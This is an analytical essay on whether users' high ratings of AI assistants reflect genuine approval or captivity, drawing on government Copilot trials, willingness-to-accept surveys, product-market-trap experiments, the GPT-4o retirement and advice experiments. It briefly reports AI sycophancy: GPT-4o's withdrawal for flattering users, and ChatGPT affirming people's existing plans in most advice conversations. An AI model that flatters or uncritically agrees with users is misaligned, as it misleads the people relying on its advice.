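In these trials, the staff whom the Department for Business and Trade picked at random come closest to people who had an assistant chosen for them. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between them and the volunteers, which is some evidence that enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the high scores. But only 54 of the 300 people in the results came from the random group. Roughly 18% of that group took part, against 35% of the volunteers. Participants had to record every task in a diary for a week, and the randomly chosen staff who were willing to do that may have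 been the ones who liked Copilot. The group was also so small that the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

The diaries also recorded opinions of Copilot on individual tasks, and these were more mixed. Hardly anybody was dissatisfied with Copilot overall, but users were dissatisfied with it in 23% of the cases where they had made or edited slides, and in 5 of the 14 cases where they had used it for scheduling. People can forgive an assistant for bad slides if it takes good minutes. This raises the overall score, and someone whose job is making slides would learn little from it.

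### Wanting to keep the licence

Asking people whether they would give up an assistant measures endorsement better than asking whether they are satisfied, because it makes them consider an alternative. But in these trials the alternative was having no Copilot. A civil servant who preferred Claude to Copilot, and Copilot to nothing, would be among the 82% who didn't want to go back.

Some staff could hardly have compared Copilot with other AI tools. The Department for Business and Trade found that very few users knew about the others it was trialling, and most couldn't say which tool would suit their job best. One user who had experience of other accessibility software strongly preferred Copilot, which is closer to endorsement. Neurodivergent users were more likely than others to recommend it. Users with disabilities seem to have had more trouble than others readjusting when the licences ended,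 so some of the people with the best reasons to approve of Copilot may also have been among the most dependent on it.

Participants in the Australian Treasury's Copilot trial often compared it unfavourably with ChatGPT and Claude. Of those surveyed beforehand, 79% had at least a little personal experience with generative AI. Some had found their own unrestricted version of Copilot better than the one at work, which had little or no access to the internet. The Treasury's security rules were partly responsible, and it isn't clear that a rival product would have satisfied participants either. For tasks involving protected information, these volunteers may have been captive to one brand for good reason.

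Keeping a licence also cost the users nothing, so an assistant would be worth keeping even if it helped only twice a month. In the wider Australian government trial, 86% of participants wanted to keep Copilot but only one in three used it daily, according to *Evaluation findings*.

Staff may exaggerate an assistant's benefits to keep it. DWP surveyed its users in February 2025, when their licences were due to run out at the end of March, and asked how interested they were in an extension. Its evaluators acknowledge that wanting to keep access may have influenced what users reported about time savings. Fear of annoying a manager can also inflate the ratings of an assistant that staff are stuck with.

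### What happened when somebody measured the benefits

The cross-government experiment's best-known result is that Copilot saved users 26 minutes a day. Users estimated the time saved by picking a range, such as "more than an hour", from a list, and the experiment had no formal comparison group. In a statement to the UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025) record, the government said the experiment had "a robust methodology".

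DWP compared its Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, though this also relied on what people reported. Before the researchers adjusted for interest in AI, the estimate was 12 minutes or less. They asked about that interest after the trial had started, so users had to remember how interested they had been before they got Copilot. If months of using it had changed those memories, the adjustment could have made the estimate less accurate.

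The Department for Business and Trade watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. An analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. People with Copilot summarised two reports in about 13 minutes, against 42 minutes for those without, and their summaries were more accurate. In Excel they were slower (25 minutes against about 21) and less accurate. Yet the department had estimated from the diaries that Copilot saved an average of 36 minutes on each piece of data analysis, after subtracting time spent on unused output and on tasks people did only because they had Copilot. Each group had only two or three people, so one skilled Excel user could have changed the result. Still, the comparison suggests that people can misjudge whether an assistant has saved them time.

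In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, report a much larger experiment on 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. The firms recruited the workers and gave Copilot to a randomly chosen half. Instead of relying on workers' answers, the experiment used Microsoft's software to record how long everyone spent on email, documents and meetings. Workers who were offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than they otherwise would have. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours for people who used it in at least half the weeks because of the offer. Time in meetings didn't change. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* reports that a 2026 update puts the saving at about 1.4 hours for everyone offered access in the second half of the trial.

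An hour and 18 minutes a week saved on email alone is about 16 minutes a working day, so the civil servants' estimates aren't absurd. But spending less time on email doesn't necessarily make a department more productive. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had led to higher productivity, although it hadn't collected much data on the question. Of the 49 managers who answered the Australian Treasury's survey, 80% had seen no effect on the timeliness of their team's work and 65% had seen none on its quality. Satisfied users may still be right that Copilot makes their day more pleasant, even if their managers can't see a difference.

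Dillon and colleagues also found that use of Copilot depended heavily on the employer. The average worker with a licence used it in 41% of weeks, but the firms' averages ranged from 6% to 75%. Which firm someone worked for predicted their use better than how much they emailed, wrote and attended meetings. The researchers suspect that training and management explain some of this. If so, high use at a firm may reflect managers' enthusiasm for Copilot rather than workers' satisfaction with it.

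### Why did the Australian volunteers become less happy?

None of the 100 people who answered both main surveys in the Australian Treasury's trial had a negative view of using Copilot there at the start, but 21 did by the end. The British departments couldn't have detected such a change reliably, because neither had surveyed its staff before they started using Copilot. By contrast, half of DWP's users recalled being extremely interested in a licence at first, and 77% were extremely interested in keeping it.

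High expectations were part of the problem in Australia. Before the trial, 85% of the volunteers expected Copilot to speed up their work, and afterwards 49% agreed that it had. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, they had a high comparison level, formed partly by using other assistants at home. The Australian trial also took place a few months before the British ones, when Copilot was less developed.

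Many of the disappointed volunteers stopped using Copilot, which they could not have done in a compulsory rollout. The share of respondents who used it less than once a week, or never, rose from 24% to 40% over four of the trial's short fortnightly surveys, though few people answered some of them. A poll limited to weekly users would have missed these people.

Satisfaction with their jobs rose over the same period, from 69% to 83%. The rise can't be attributed to Copilot, because the trial had no comparison group and began a week after the national Budget, one of the Treasury's busiest times. Employers who ask staff about morale after introducing an assistant may likewise be measuring seasonal changes in workload.

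### From a pilot to a compulsory rollout

Satisfaction may fall when an employer extends an assistant from a successful pilot to all staff. Suppose 30% of staff volunteer for the pilot and 90% of them are satisfied. If only 60% of the other staff are satisfied when they get the assistant, the score for the whole workforce will be 69%. This fall of 21 points could occur because the pilot left out most of the people who would be hard to please, even if the product hasn't got worse and nobody is annoyed at being made to use it.

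Requiring people to use an assistant could raise or lower its satisfaction score. Pilot users have an assistant that their colleagues lack and may soon lose it, which gives them a reason to praise it. That reason disappears once the assistant is permanent, but some reluctant users may come to accept it while others come to resent it.

None of the four government evaluations can show which effect is larger, because none required staff to use Copilot, and even those recruited at random could ignore it. High scores from these trials are good evidence that many office workers like Copilot when using it is optional, but weak evidence of how they would rate it if they had to use it.

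### Using it more while trusting it less

American polling has found trust in the AI industry weakening while use kept rising. In a workplace, the same pattern could indicate dependence. A programmer who distrusts an assistant's code might still use it for every task because her team now sets deadlines on the assumption that everyone does. Even if she could choose which assistant to use, she would still be captive because she would need one to meet those deadlines.

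But a programmer who has learned where the assistant goes wrong could give the same answers. She might have it write more of the routine tests each month, write the security code herself, and report less trust than she did as a beginner. Her lower trust would reflect her skill, and she could stop using the assistant without much harm.

The two attitudes can coexist. One DWP user interviewed by researchers was wary of trusting Copilot with anything that needed citations and often had no time to experiment with it, but still said "I'd be gutted if I lost Copilot." Many of the others were selective too. They relied on it for meeting notes, whose accuracy 85% of survey respondents rated as good or very good, but tended to avoid it for complicated spreadsheets. They also checked its work before sending it to anyone. This looks more like informed use than helplessness, though people who volunteer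 for a trial are probably more likely to use it this way.

Asking about trust and use for each task would help distinguish selective users from dependent ones. People who trust an assistant less with legal citations and stop using it for them are selective. If they distrust its citations but keep using it because they no longer have time to look them up, they may be dependent on it. A survey that asks only how often people use AI and how much they trust it would not separate these two groups.

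### Chatbots that stand between a customer and a person

Customers have even less say over the chatbot their bank or phone company uses. They can leave the company, but few people will move their mortgage because of an irritating chatbot. Until they reach a person, they have to use whichever assistant the company has bought.

Companies often ask for a rating when a chat ends. The rating may have little to do with the chatbot, since a customer who just got a refund will probably be in a better mood than one who was refused, however well the chatbot explained the rules. Many unhappy customers may also never see the question, which is a bigger problem.

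Suppose 100 people ask a phone company's chatbot about a bill. The chatbot solves the problem for 50, 20 insist on a person and get one, and 30 give up. The company surveys only the 50 whose problem the chatbot solved, and 40 say they are satisfied. The company can then report 80% satisfaction, even though only 40 of the 100 people said they were satisfied.

Now suppose the company hides the button for reaching a person, and 10 of the 20 who would have used it give up instead.

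| | Button easy to find | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 50 | 50 |
| Customer reaches a person | 20 | 10 |
| Customer gives up | 30 | 40 |
| Satisfaction among those surveyed | 80% | 80% |
| Chats that never reach a person | 80% | 90% |

Ten more customers have gone without help, but satisfaction is unchanged. The figure in the last row has even improved, if the company counts every chat that never reaches a person as a success for the chatbot.

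A company could find out how much the lack of a button for reaching a person matters by showing one to a random half of its customers. Comparing ratings at the end of the chat wouldn't be enough, because the most annoyed customers would use the button and leave the chatbot with a more contented group. The company would have to contact everyone in both halves the next day, including those who gave up, and ask whether they got what they came for. It could also count the customers who could easily have reached a person but stayed with the chatbot. Their approval would mean more than a rating from someone who couldn't find a way to reach a person, because they had an alternative.

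## Do users' decisions agree with their ratings when something is at stake?

Users risk nothing by calling an assistant excellent. Economists tend to trust a decision more when it requires money or effort, because people then have a reason to think about their answer. But paying a high price doesn't prove approval either, since people will pay a lot to keep a product they only tolerate if they have no alternative.

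### What a price includes

Willingness to accept is the smallest payment a person would take to give something up. For an AI assistant's user, that amount depends on the alternatives as well as on the assistant.

Suppose an assistant is worth $50 a month to a user and a rival is worth $45. The user would give up the assistant for any payment above $5 a month, because they could switch to the rival. If their employer then blocks the rival and they have no other substitute, the payment would have to exceed $50. The required payment rises tenfold even though the user likes the assistant no more than before.

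Switching costs push the payment up as well. If the rival is available but moving to it takes $15 worth of effort, the user will want $20:

willingness to accept = value of the assistant − value of the best alternative + cost of switching to it

Willingness to accept reflects a user's alternatives, which a satisfaction score leaves out, but it combines them with everything else in a single figure. Another user might value the assistant at $95, have easy access to the same $45 rival, and also ask for $50 to give the assistant up. This user strongly prefers the assistant, while the one with the blocked rival is stuck with it, yet both give the same answer. A researcher could tell them apart only by finding out what each would use instead.

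### A month without AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults who use AI whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in exchange for money. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026, and kept 1,908 of the second group after cleaning the data. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and answered yes or no.

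A single answer doesn't reveal a user's exact price, but the answers together show roughly what share of users would refuse each sum. The researchers fitted a curve to those shares. The median is the sum at which the curve predicts half of users would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500.

| Willingness to accept for one month | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $3.39 | $11.48 |
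| Mean | $98.00 | $124.50 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the 2025 median as $2.27.)

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority would want a great deal of money. In 2026, 12% refused even $500, which accounts for roughly $60 of the mean. If the seven sums were offered equally often, only about 270 people saw the $500 offer, and about 33 of them refused it. Some of those refusals may have come from bogus respondents. Someone who answers at random will refuse $500 half the time, so if one respondent in ten answered at random, they would account for 5 of the 12 percentage points.

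Half of users said they would give up AI for a month for less than $12, which suggests that most could do without it for a while. That is evidence against category-level captivity being normal among AI users. It isn't conclusive, because nobody lost access or received money, and people can answer carelessly about a sacrifice they won't have to make. Some tasks can also be put off for a month, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people might want more than twelve times as much to go without AI for a year.

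The people who refused $500 could be captive, delighted or both. Regular users' median was about $37 higher than infrequent users', and using AI for work added about $9. One would expect both findings if AI is useful, but also if some people can no longer do their jobs without it.

The number of assistants a person used made no significant difference. The offer covered all assistants, so people could not fall back on a second one. If the researchers had asked people to give up only ChatGPT, using several assistants would probably have mattered a good deal, and the sums might have been much smaller.

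Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, which the researchers treat as the benefit to American consumers. This calculation compares each user's present situation with one in which only that user gives up AI. The translator who can't keep her clients without AI might refuse $500 to give it up, and her refusal would add to the estimated benefit even if she would rather nobody in her trade used AI.

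### Leaving alone and leaving together

To find out how much that comparison matters, researchers have to ask people to put one price on quitting a product by themselves and another on everyone quitting it together. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, December 2025) reports experiments that did this for social media with American college students in the summer of 2023.

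The researchers first asked students the usual question of how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer then drew an offer. If the offer was above the student's price, the student could take that amount and leave. If it was below, the student kept the account and got nothing. A student who named an inflated price could therefore miss an offer worth taking, and one who named a low price could end up leaving for too little. The researchers said they would select one student at each university and check profiles and phone records to make sure that the student stayed away.

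Next, students again stated how much they would need to be paid to leave, this time supposing that the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave in return for payment. Finally, they chose between two outcomes for the whole group, including themselves: everyone stays or everyone leaves. The researchers promised to pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so that students would not feel guilty about choosing for them. The researchers also asked questions to find out how much each student would pay for the preferred outcome, or would need to be paid to accept the other one.

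| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the main sample | 371 | 235 |
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed to leave when the others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Average value of everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users who preferred everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

By the usual measure, TikTok was worth $55 to its average user over four weeks, yet that user would have paid $24 for the whole group to lose it. Together, these figures imply that a student who quit TikTok alone would be $79 worse off than at a university without it. Of that loss, $24 comes from TikTok existing there and $55 from being the one person without it. The $55 is a real loss, but much of it comes from other people's use of the product.

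Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Each person is better off using the product if others do, but would be even better off if nobody used it. Among students who said they would rather live in a world without the platform, the most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out, mentioned by 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, which is a different problem because it doesn't depend on other people using the product.

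The same procedure gave a different result for navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users needed payment to quit on their own, and a smaller payment to quit if everyone else did too. So the method doesn't automatically produce a preference for everyone to quit.

The evidence for Instagram is weaker than for TikTok. Fewer than half of Instagram users preferred everyone to leave, and the median user would have wanted about $10 to agree to it. The answers changed when the researchers asked students which world they would rather live in. Only 33% of TikTok users chose a world without TikTok, while 57% of Instagram users chose one without Instagram. Some TikTok users may have preferred a four-week break to losing the app for good.

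The mass deactivation never took place because the researchers didn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Students in the Instagram and navigation experiments had put the chance of it happening at about 45%, so they had some reason to answer seriously, but nobody has observed whether they would have been glad of the result. Also, only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part, and those who declined probably liked the platforms more. Even among the Instagram users who declined, 39% preferred a world without Instagram.

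A product can become harder to give up without getting better. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) points out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Neither a high price for leaving nor a low number of departures would show whether this had happened.

### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

Three of the same economists and two colleagues then looked for a similar trap in AI. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026) reports a study of about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Parents named the most they would pay for three months of a premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. They gave a separate answer for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in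 their state used AI.

One parent in every hundred received either the subscription or cash, depending on their bid in whichever of the four cases came closest to the truth, so parents had a reason to answer honestly in all of them. Each increase of 10 percentage points in other teenagers' use raised the average bid by $1.83. An increase from 20% to 80% raised it by about $11, or more than 60%, for the same subscription.

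The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had used AI for learning later did nearly 20% worse on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills, but in the main experiment they bid almost exactly as much as the other parents.

The warning did change parents' views of a collective ban. Of the parents who had read it, 57% said they would prefer that no student could use AI and that everyone learned as before, compared with 44% of those who had read only about AI's benefits. Many parents who would rather no student had AI were apparently willing to pay for it while other students had it.

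Another possible explanation is that parents take other families' use of AI as a sign that it works. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in two further experiments. If so, hearing that more teenagers used AI should have made parents rate it more highly and find a ban less attractive. Neither effect was statistically significant. In one of these experiments, most of the 200 parents said they wouldn't let their child use AI if the child's peers didn't.

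The parents' own explanations only partly support this. Among those who favoured a ban but let their child use AI, about 20% mentioned a fear of falling behind. This was the most common kind of reason, but most parents gave others. Chicago Booth, where one of the researchers works, says parents see AI as more socially necessary than beneficial. That seems a little too strong, since parents who hadn't read the warning still expected AI to improve students' skills on average.

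The evidence for the two halves of the finding also differs, because parents could gain or lose something by their bids but not by supporting a ban. The bids were for a premium plan, and a parent who refused to buy one could still let the child use a free assistant. The experiment therefore measures pressure to have better AI more directly than it measures an inability to do without any. The results also leave out the half of parents who started the experiment but could not answer a question about how the bidding worked.

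### How far does the trap extend?

The parents who buy AI but would ban it are in much the same position as the translator. They can choose ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude and switch next month, but they can't choose a school year in which the other students have no AI. This is category-level captivity, and a parent subject to it might honestly give the chosen assistant 9 out of 10.

It arises most easily where people compete for something in limited supply. If universities have a fixed number of places, one student's better essay pushes another down the list. Freelancers bidding for the same contract and employees competing for one promotion are in a similar situation. In each case, somebody who gives up AI loses ground to those who keep using it, and the loss grows as more people use it.

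For much of what people do with assistants, such as asking for a recipe or a summary of a long letter, they lose nothing when a neighbour does the same. These uses are closer to the navigation apps, which people valued even when they considered everyone giving them up together. Someone who uses an assistant for company may find it painful to give up, but it would be just as painful if everyone else gave it up too, and a collective ban would only make things worse.

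Other people's use of a product can make it harder to do without, even when nobody is competing. Social media users mostly feared being left out rather than losing a contest. A bank might close its telephone line because most customers are happy to use a chatbot, leaving the rest with no other way to get help. Deadlines set on the assumption that everyone uses AI also put pressure on people who don't use it.

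Work is therefore the hardest area to judge. The Stanford surveys found that people who used AI for work put a somewhat higher value on it, but didn't ask whether they would rather their whole occupation gave it up. In the social media experiments, asking about giving it up collectively reversed the sign of the answer. It might not do so for AI, because many workers could well want their colleagues to keep a tool that spares all of them some tedious typing.

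### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a popular model, from ChatGPT. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed its decision within 24 hours after an outcry from paying customers, and restored GPT-4o for subscribers. It then retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

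This was closer to a real test than any survey question about giving up an assistant, because people who had used GPT-4o the day before suddenly couldn't. Protesting also took some time and effort, while switching took almost none because the replacement came from the same company and was in the same app. Asking for the old model back after trying the replacement is better evidence of approval than a high rating from someone who has never tried anything else.

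OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers had said that they needed more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas, and that they preferred its conversational style. Needing time is a switching cost, which would fade once people had adapted their prompts and habits. Preferring the style could be approval, attachment or both.

Some users were clearly attached to GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published shortly before the final retirement, describes people trying to recreate the model and includes a psychologist's explanation of why they found it hard to let go. They could do this because software developers could still connect their own programs to GPT-4o, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) confirms. Building a replacement takes more effort than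 signing a petition, so it shows how strongly these people felt, but not whether the model was good for them. OpenAI had withdrawn an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 for flattering its users, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style.

The way OpenAI removed the model may also have made people want it more. Losing a choice without warning tends to cause reactance, and OpenAI's quick reversal in August showed that complaining could work. Some of those who complained might have switched to GPT-5 within a month if both models had stayed available.

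OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. If ChatGPT had 500 million users that day, 0.1% would be half a million people. The percentage may also understate how common the protesters' preference was, because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty was a subscriber, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option, and they had to pick it from a menu instead of accepting the default.

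Two per cent is still a small share. The protests show that some users cared a great deal about the model, but not how most people felt about it. Everyone else's silence doesn't prove that they preferred GPT-5, since many probably never noticed which model was answering them.

### Do people bid more for the models they rate highly?

Controlled experiments can collect ratings and bids from the same people. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four unnamed models side by side, on four kinds of topic. One was a standard open model, two had extra training on people's preferences, and the fourth received a description of the participant. After each round, participants ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each, up to $10.

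People bid the most for the model they rated highest 72.3% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance. The best-rated model scored nearly 6 points more than the standard one, and people bid an average of 43 cents a week more for it.

However, the paper calls the bids hypothetical. The instructions said that a high enough bid would win a subscription at cost price, but the researchers told participants afterwards that they couldn't supply any subscriptions. Some participants may have believed the offer was real while they were bidding, but nobody bought anything, so the experiment can't show whether ratings agree with what people would spend.

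People also gave their ratings and bids within minutes of each other, using similar sliders on a screen. Someone who has just given a model 85 out of 100 will probably want to bid more for it than for one they gave 40, if only to be consistent. Ratings and rankings, which are both opinions, agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Bids agreed with ratings about as well as rankings did, so they may have added little information beyond the ratings.

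People's behaviour matched their stated favourites much less well. The researchers recorded which model people wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each. These measures agreed with the stated favourites only about 30% to 39% of the time, not far above chance. This doesn't mean the ratings were wrong, because participants had to talk to all four models and might write more to a poor one if it kept misunderstanding them. Two minutes of typing is also weak evidence of which model someone would choose to use for a year.

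### Better-rated advice, same decision

Another experiment did put real money at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered about 420 participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT in a live chat, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without discussing it.

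People who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as more rational and more trustworthy, and its advice as more convincing, than people who talked to a human did. The gaps were about 0.9 standard deviations, so a typical person with an AI adviser rated it higher than roughly four-fifths of the others rated their human one.

The experiment detected no difference in their donations. They averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. Each average has a margin of error of about £4, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the donations showed nothing like the large gap in the ratings.

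The human advisers had some disadvantages. They wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, against 525 for ChatGPT, and over a third of the people they advised suspected they were talking to an AI. The main results were the same among those who believed their adviser was human.

ChatGPT's tendency to agree may help explain why it was so popular but changed people's plans so little, since being told your plan is good is pleasant and gives you no reason to change it. ChatGPT affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People also tended to see agreeable advisers of either kind as less manipulative.

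The similar donations are less surprising because the advisers recommended similar amounts. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT's average was £36.70 and the human advisers' was £35.90. If people had followed the advice exactly, the two groups would have given nearly the same amount on average, however much more they trusted ChatGPT.

The experiment shows that a high rating for advice needn't mean the advice had much influence. It is weaker evidence of whether people valued the adviser, because the money at stake was a gift to charity, not payment for access to ChatGPT. Someone could donate exactly what they had planned and still be willing to pay for another conversation.

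## How could approval be told apart from captivity?

An office worker who is allowed to use only one assistant can come to like it and honestly say so in surveys. We need to decide whether to count that as approval or captivity before looking for a test to tell them apart. Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he decides they are sour. Elster (2016) uses the story in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, to question theories that judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. On such a theory, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them from him.

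Elster called this an adaptive preference. An employer would make the same mistake if it blocked every assistant but one and then justified the block by citing staff satisfaction that the block itself had produced.

The economist Amartya Sen used harsher cases to argue against measuring welfare by happiness or satisfaction. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Sen observed that somebody who is hungry, homeless and ill can still be happy after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed things that everyone should be able to do, and she considers a preference adaptive when injustice, oppression, ignorance or habit has led people not to want one of them.

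An AI assistant matters much less than food or shelter. The philosopher Serene Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, and liking a slightly dull assistant hardly does. But Sen's point about measurement still applies, because a satisfaction score can rise when people hope for less.

Some philosophers defend adapted preferences. A pianist who gives up on a concert career and grows to love teaching has adapted to what was possible, but it would be strange to call that love fake. The philosopher Ben Colburn considered preferences defective if they formed through influences hidden from the person. Bruckner (2011) argued in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn hadn't shown anything wrong with such preferences. Bruckner has also defended many adapted preferences as rational, provided people approve of them on reflection.

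Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. A civil servant who is content with the only assistant that security rules allow may have decided that secrecy matters more than convenience. Khader warns against mistaking a trade-off like this for a distorted wish.

Liking counts as endorsement if it would survive good alternatives, however it began. The office worker endorses the permitted assistant if they would still approve of it after the employer lifted the block and they tried the rivals. If the liking would disappear at that point, it depended on the block. While the block is in place, neither the office worker nor anyone who surveys them can find out which is true.

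### Several unknowns in one number

A satisfaction score adds several things together:

reported score = endorsement + adaptation to captivity + survey effects + error

Endorsement here is the rating people would give if they could easily leave for a good alternative. Adaptation is the amount captivity adds to that rating, which is negative if people resent being captive. Survey effects are consistent distortions, such as favouring the first answer on a list. Error is random variation, such as chance differences in who was sampled.

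Suppose two assistants both score 75, and for each of them survey effects add 4 points and error adds 1. The first could have 70 points of endorsement and no adaptation, while the second has 58 points of endorsement and 12 of adaptation. Surveying ten times as many people would shrink the error but leave the other components unchanged.

To separate the terms, researchers need a second measurement in which one term changes and the others stay the same. This is hard to arrange because the terms can affect each other. For example, staff who can't leave an assistant may also be afraid to criticise it, so captivity can change the survey effects. The table lists five ways to try to separate the terms.

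| Test | Expected if users endorse the product | Expected if users are captive | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions about alternatives | They could switch but would choose it again | They couldn't switch, or would choose something else | People misjudge products they haven't tried |
| Unexplained loyalty | They plan to stay about as firmly as their satisfaction predicts | They plan to stay more firmly than that | Fondness for a brand looks the same, and contented captives don't stand out |
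| List experiment | Hidden and open answers agree | Hidden answers are less favourable, if people fear to criticise | People undercount long lists, and sincere likings look like endorsement |
| Reform that makes leaving easier | Few people leave | Many leave the worst products | Companies cut prices, or the reform is too weak |
| Funded switch offered at random | Few leave, and ratings are the same with and without the offer | Many leave, or the offer changes the ratings | Surveys lose the people who leave |

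### Asking about alternatives

The easiest improvement is to ask about alternatives separately from satisfaction. A survey could ask which other assistants people have used in the past month, whether they are allowed to use another for the same work, and which, if any, they would choose if all were free. Someone who gives an assistant 8 out of 10, has used two rivals and would choose it again probably endorses it. An 8 from someone who has never used another assistant is much harder to interpret.

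An experiment on search engines shows how far people can misjudge an alternative. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American computer users in spring 2024, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. Among the Google users, 61% said Google was a lot better than Bing, and 1.3% said Bing was a lot better. The researchers then asked one group to choose between the two and showed them how to change their browser's default. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group chose Bing.

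Those people were free to leave, and leaving took a minute. A survey would have counted nearly all of them as endorsing Google. But the researchers paid another group to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of the people who switched kept it when they could choose again without being paid. Apparently, some Google users had underrated Bing because they didn't know it. In another part of the experiment, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page. Their figures suggest that Google users had expected Bing's results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

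People may also misjudge how hard it would be to leave. Battacharya and colleagues found that bank customers' own estimates of the hassle and risk of switching didn't significantly predict who would switch. It is probably safer to ask about facts, such as whether an employer permits a second assistant, than to ask people to imagine switching.

### Loyalty that satisfaction doesn't explain

Many companies already ask customers how satisfied they are and how likely they are to stay. Rego, Morgan and Fornell (2013), in *Reexamining the Market Share--Customer Satisfaction Relationship*, combined the two answers into a measure of unexplained loyalty, which is how much more loyal a company's customers are than their satisfaction would predict. The surpluses and shortfalls that Battacharya and colleagues found among bank customers are the same measure for individuals:

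unexplained loyalty = stated intention to stay − intention predicted from satisfaction

The prediction comes from the straight line that best fits everybody's answers. Suppose both questions use a scale from 1 to 10 and the line is predicted loyalty = 2 + 0.7 × satisfaction. An employee who rates an assistant 5 should rate her chance of still using it next year at 5.5. If she answers 10 because her employer has signed a long contract, her unexplained loyalty is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5.

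In some cases where the researchers knew who had a choice, the surplus was larger for people who were less free to leave, as it should be if it reflects captivity. Among utility customers who were more loyal than predicted, it averaged 0.83 in American states where people can't change supplier and 0.58 in states where they can. Among gym members, it was largest for those with a yearly contract and a cancellation charge (0.99) and smallest for those who paid monthly and could leave without a charge (0.78).

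Other cases are harder to interpret. Apple's customers had far more unexplained loyalty than those of Compaq, a former computer maker (4.56 against −1.37). This could come from affection for Apple or from the trouble of moving to another system. To separate the two motives, Battacharya and colleagues took bank customers with a large surplus of unexplained loyalty and divided them by satisfaction, calling the more satisfied half "elective stayers" and the less satisfied half "prisoners". The bank's profit from elective stayers grew over the following months, while the growth among prisoners wasn't statistically significant.

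This division can identify captive users who are unhappy, but it can't tell contented ones from users who stay by choice. An office worker who has grown to like the only permitted assistant is satisfied and fully expects to keep using it, so they would count as an elective stayer.

The method is also unsuited to detecting captivity that affects everyone. The line runs through the middle of the answers, so the surpluses and shortfalls always cancel out. If AI became equally hard for everybody to do without, all users would become surer of staying, the line would move up with them, and unexplained loyalty would still average zero.

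### Hiding individual answers

If staff praise an assistant because they are afraid of their employer, a list experiment might reveal it. Political scientists used this method to find out whether Russians who told pollsters they supported Vladimir Putin meant it. They randomly divided people into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians, and the other saw the same three names plus Putin's. Everyone said how many they supported but not which ones, so an answer of "two" didn't reveal what that person thought of Putin.

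In January 2015, people shown a list of three names supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same list plus Putin supported 1.92. His estimated support is therefore 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81, or 81%. A direct question gave 86%. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) took results like these as a sign that most of the support was sincere.

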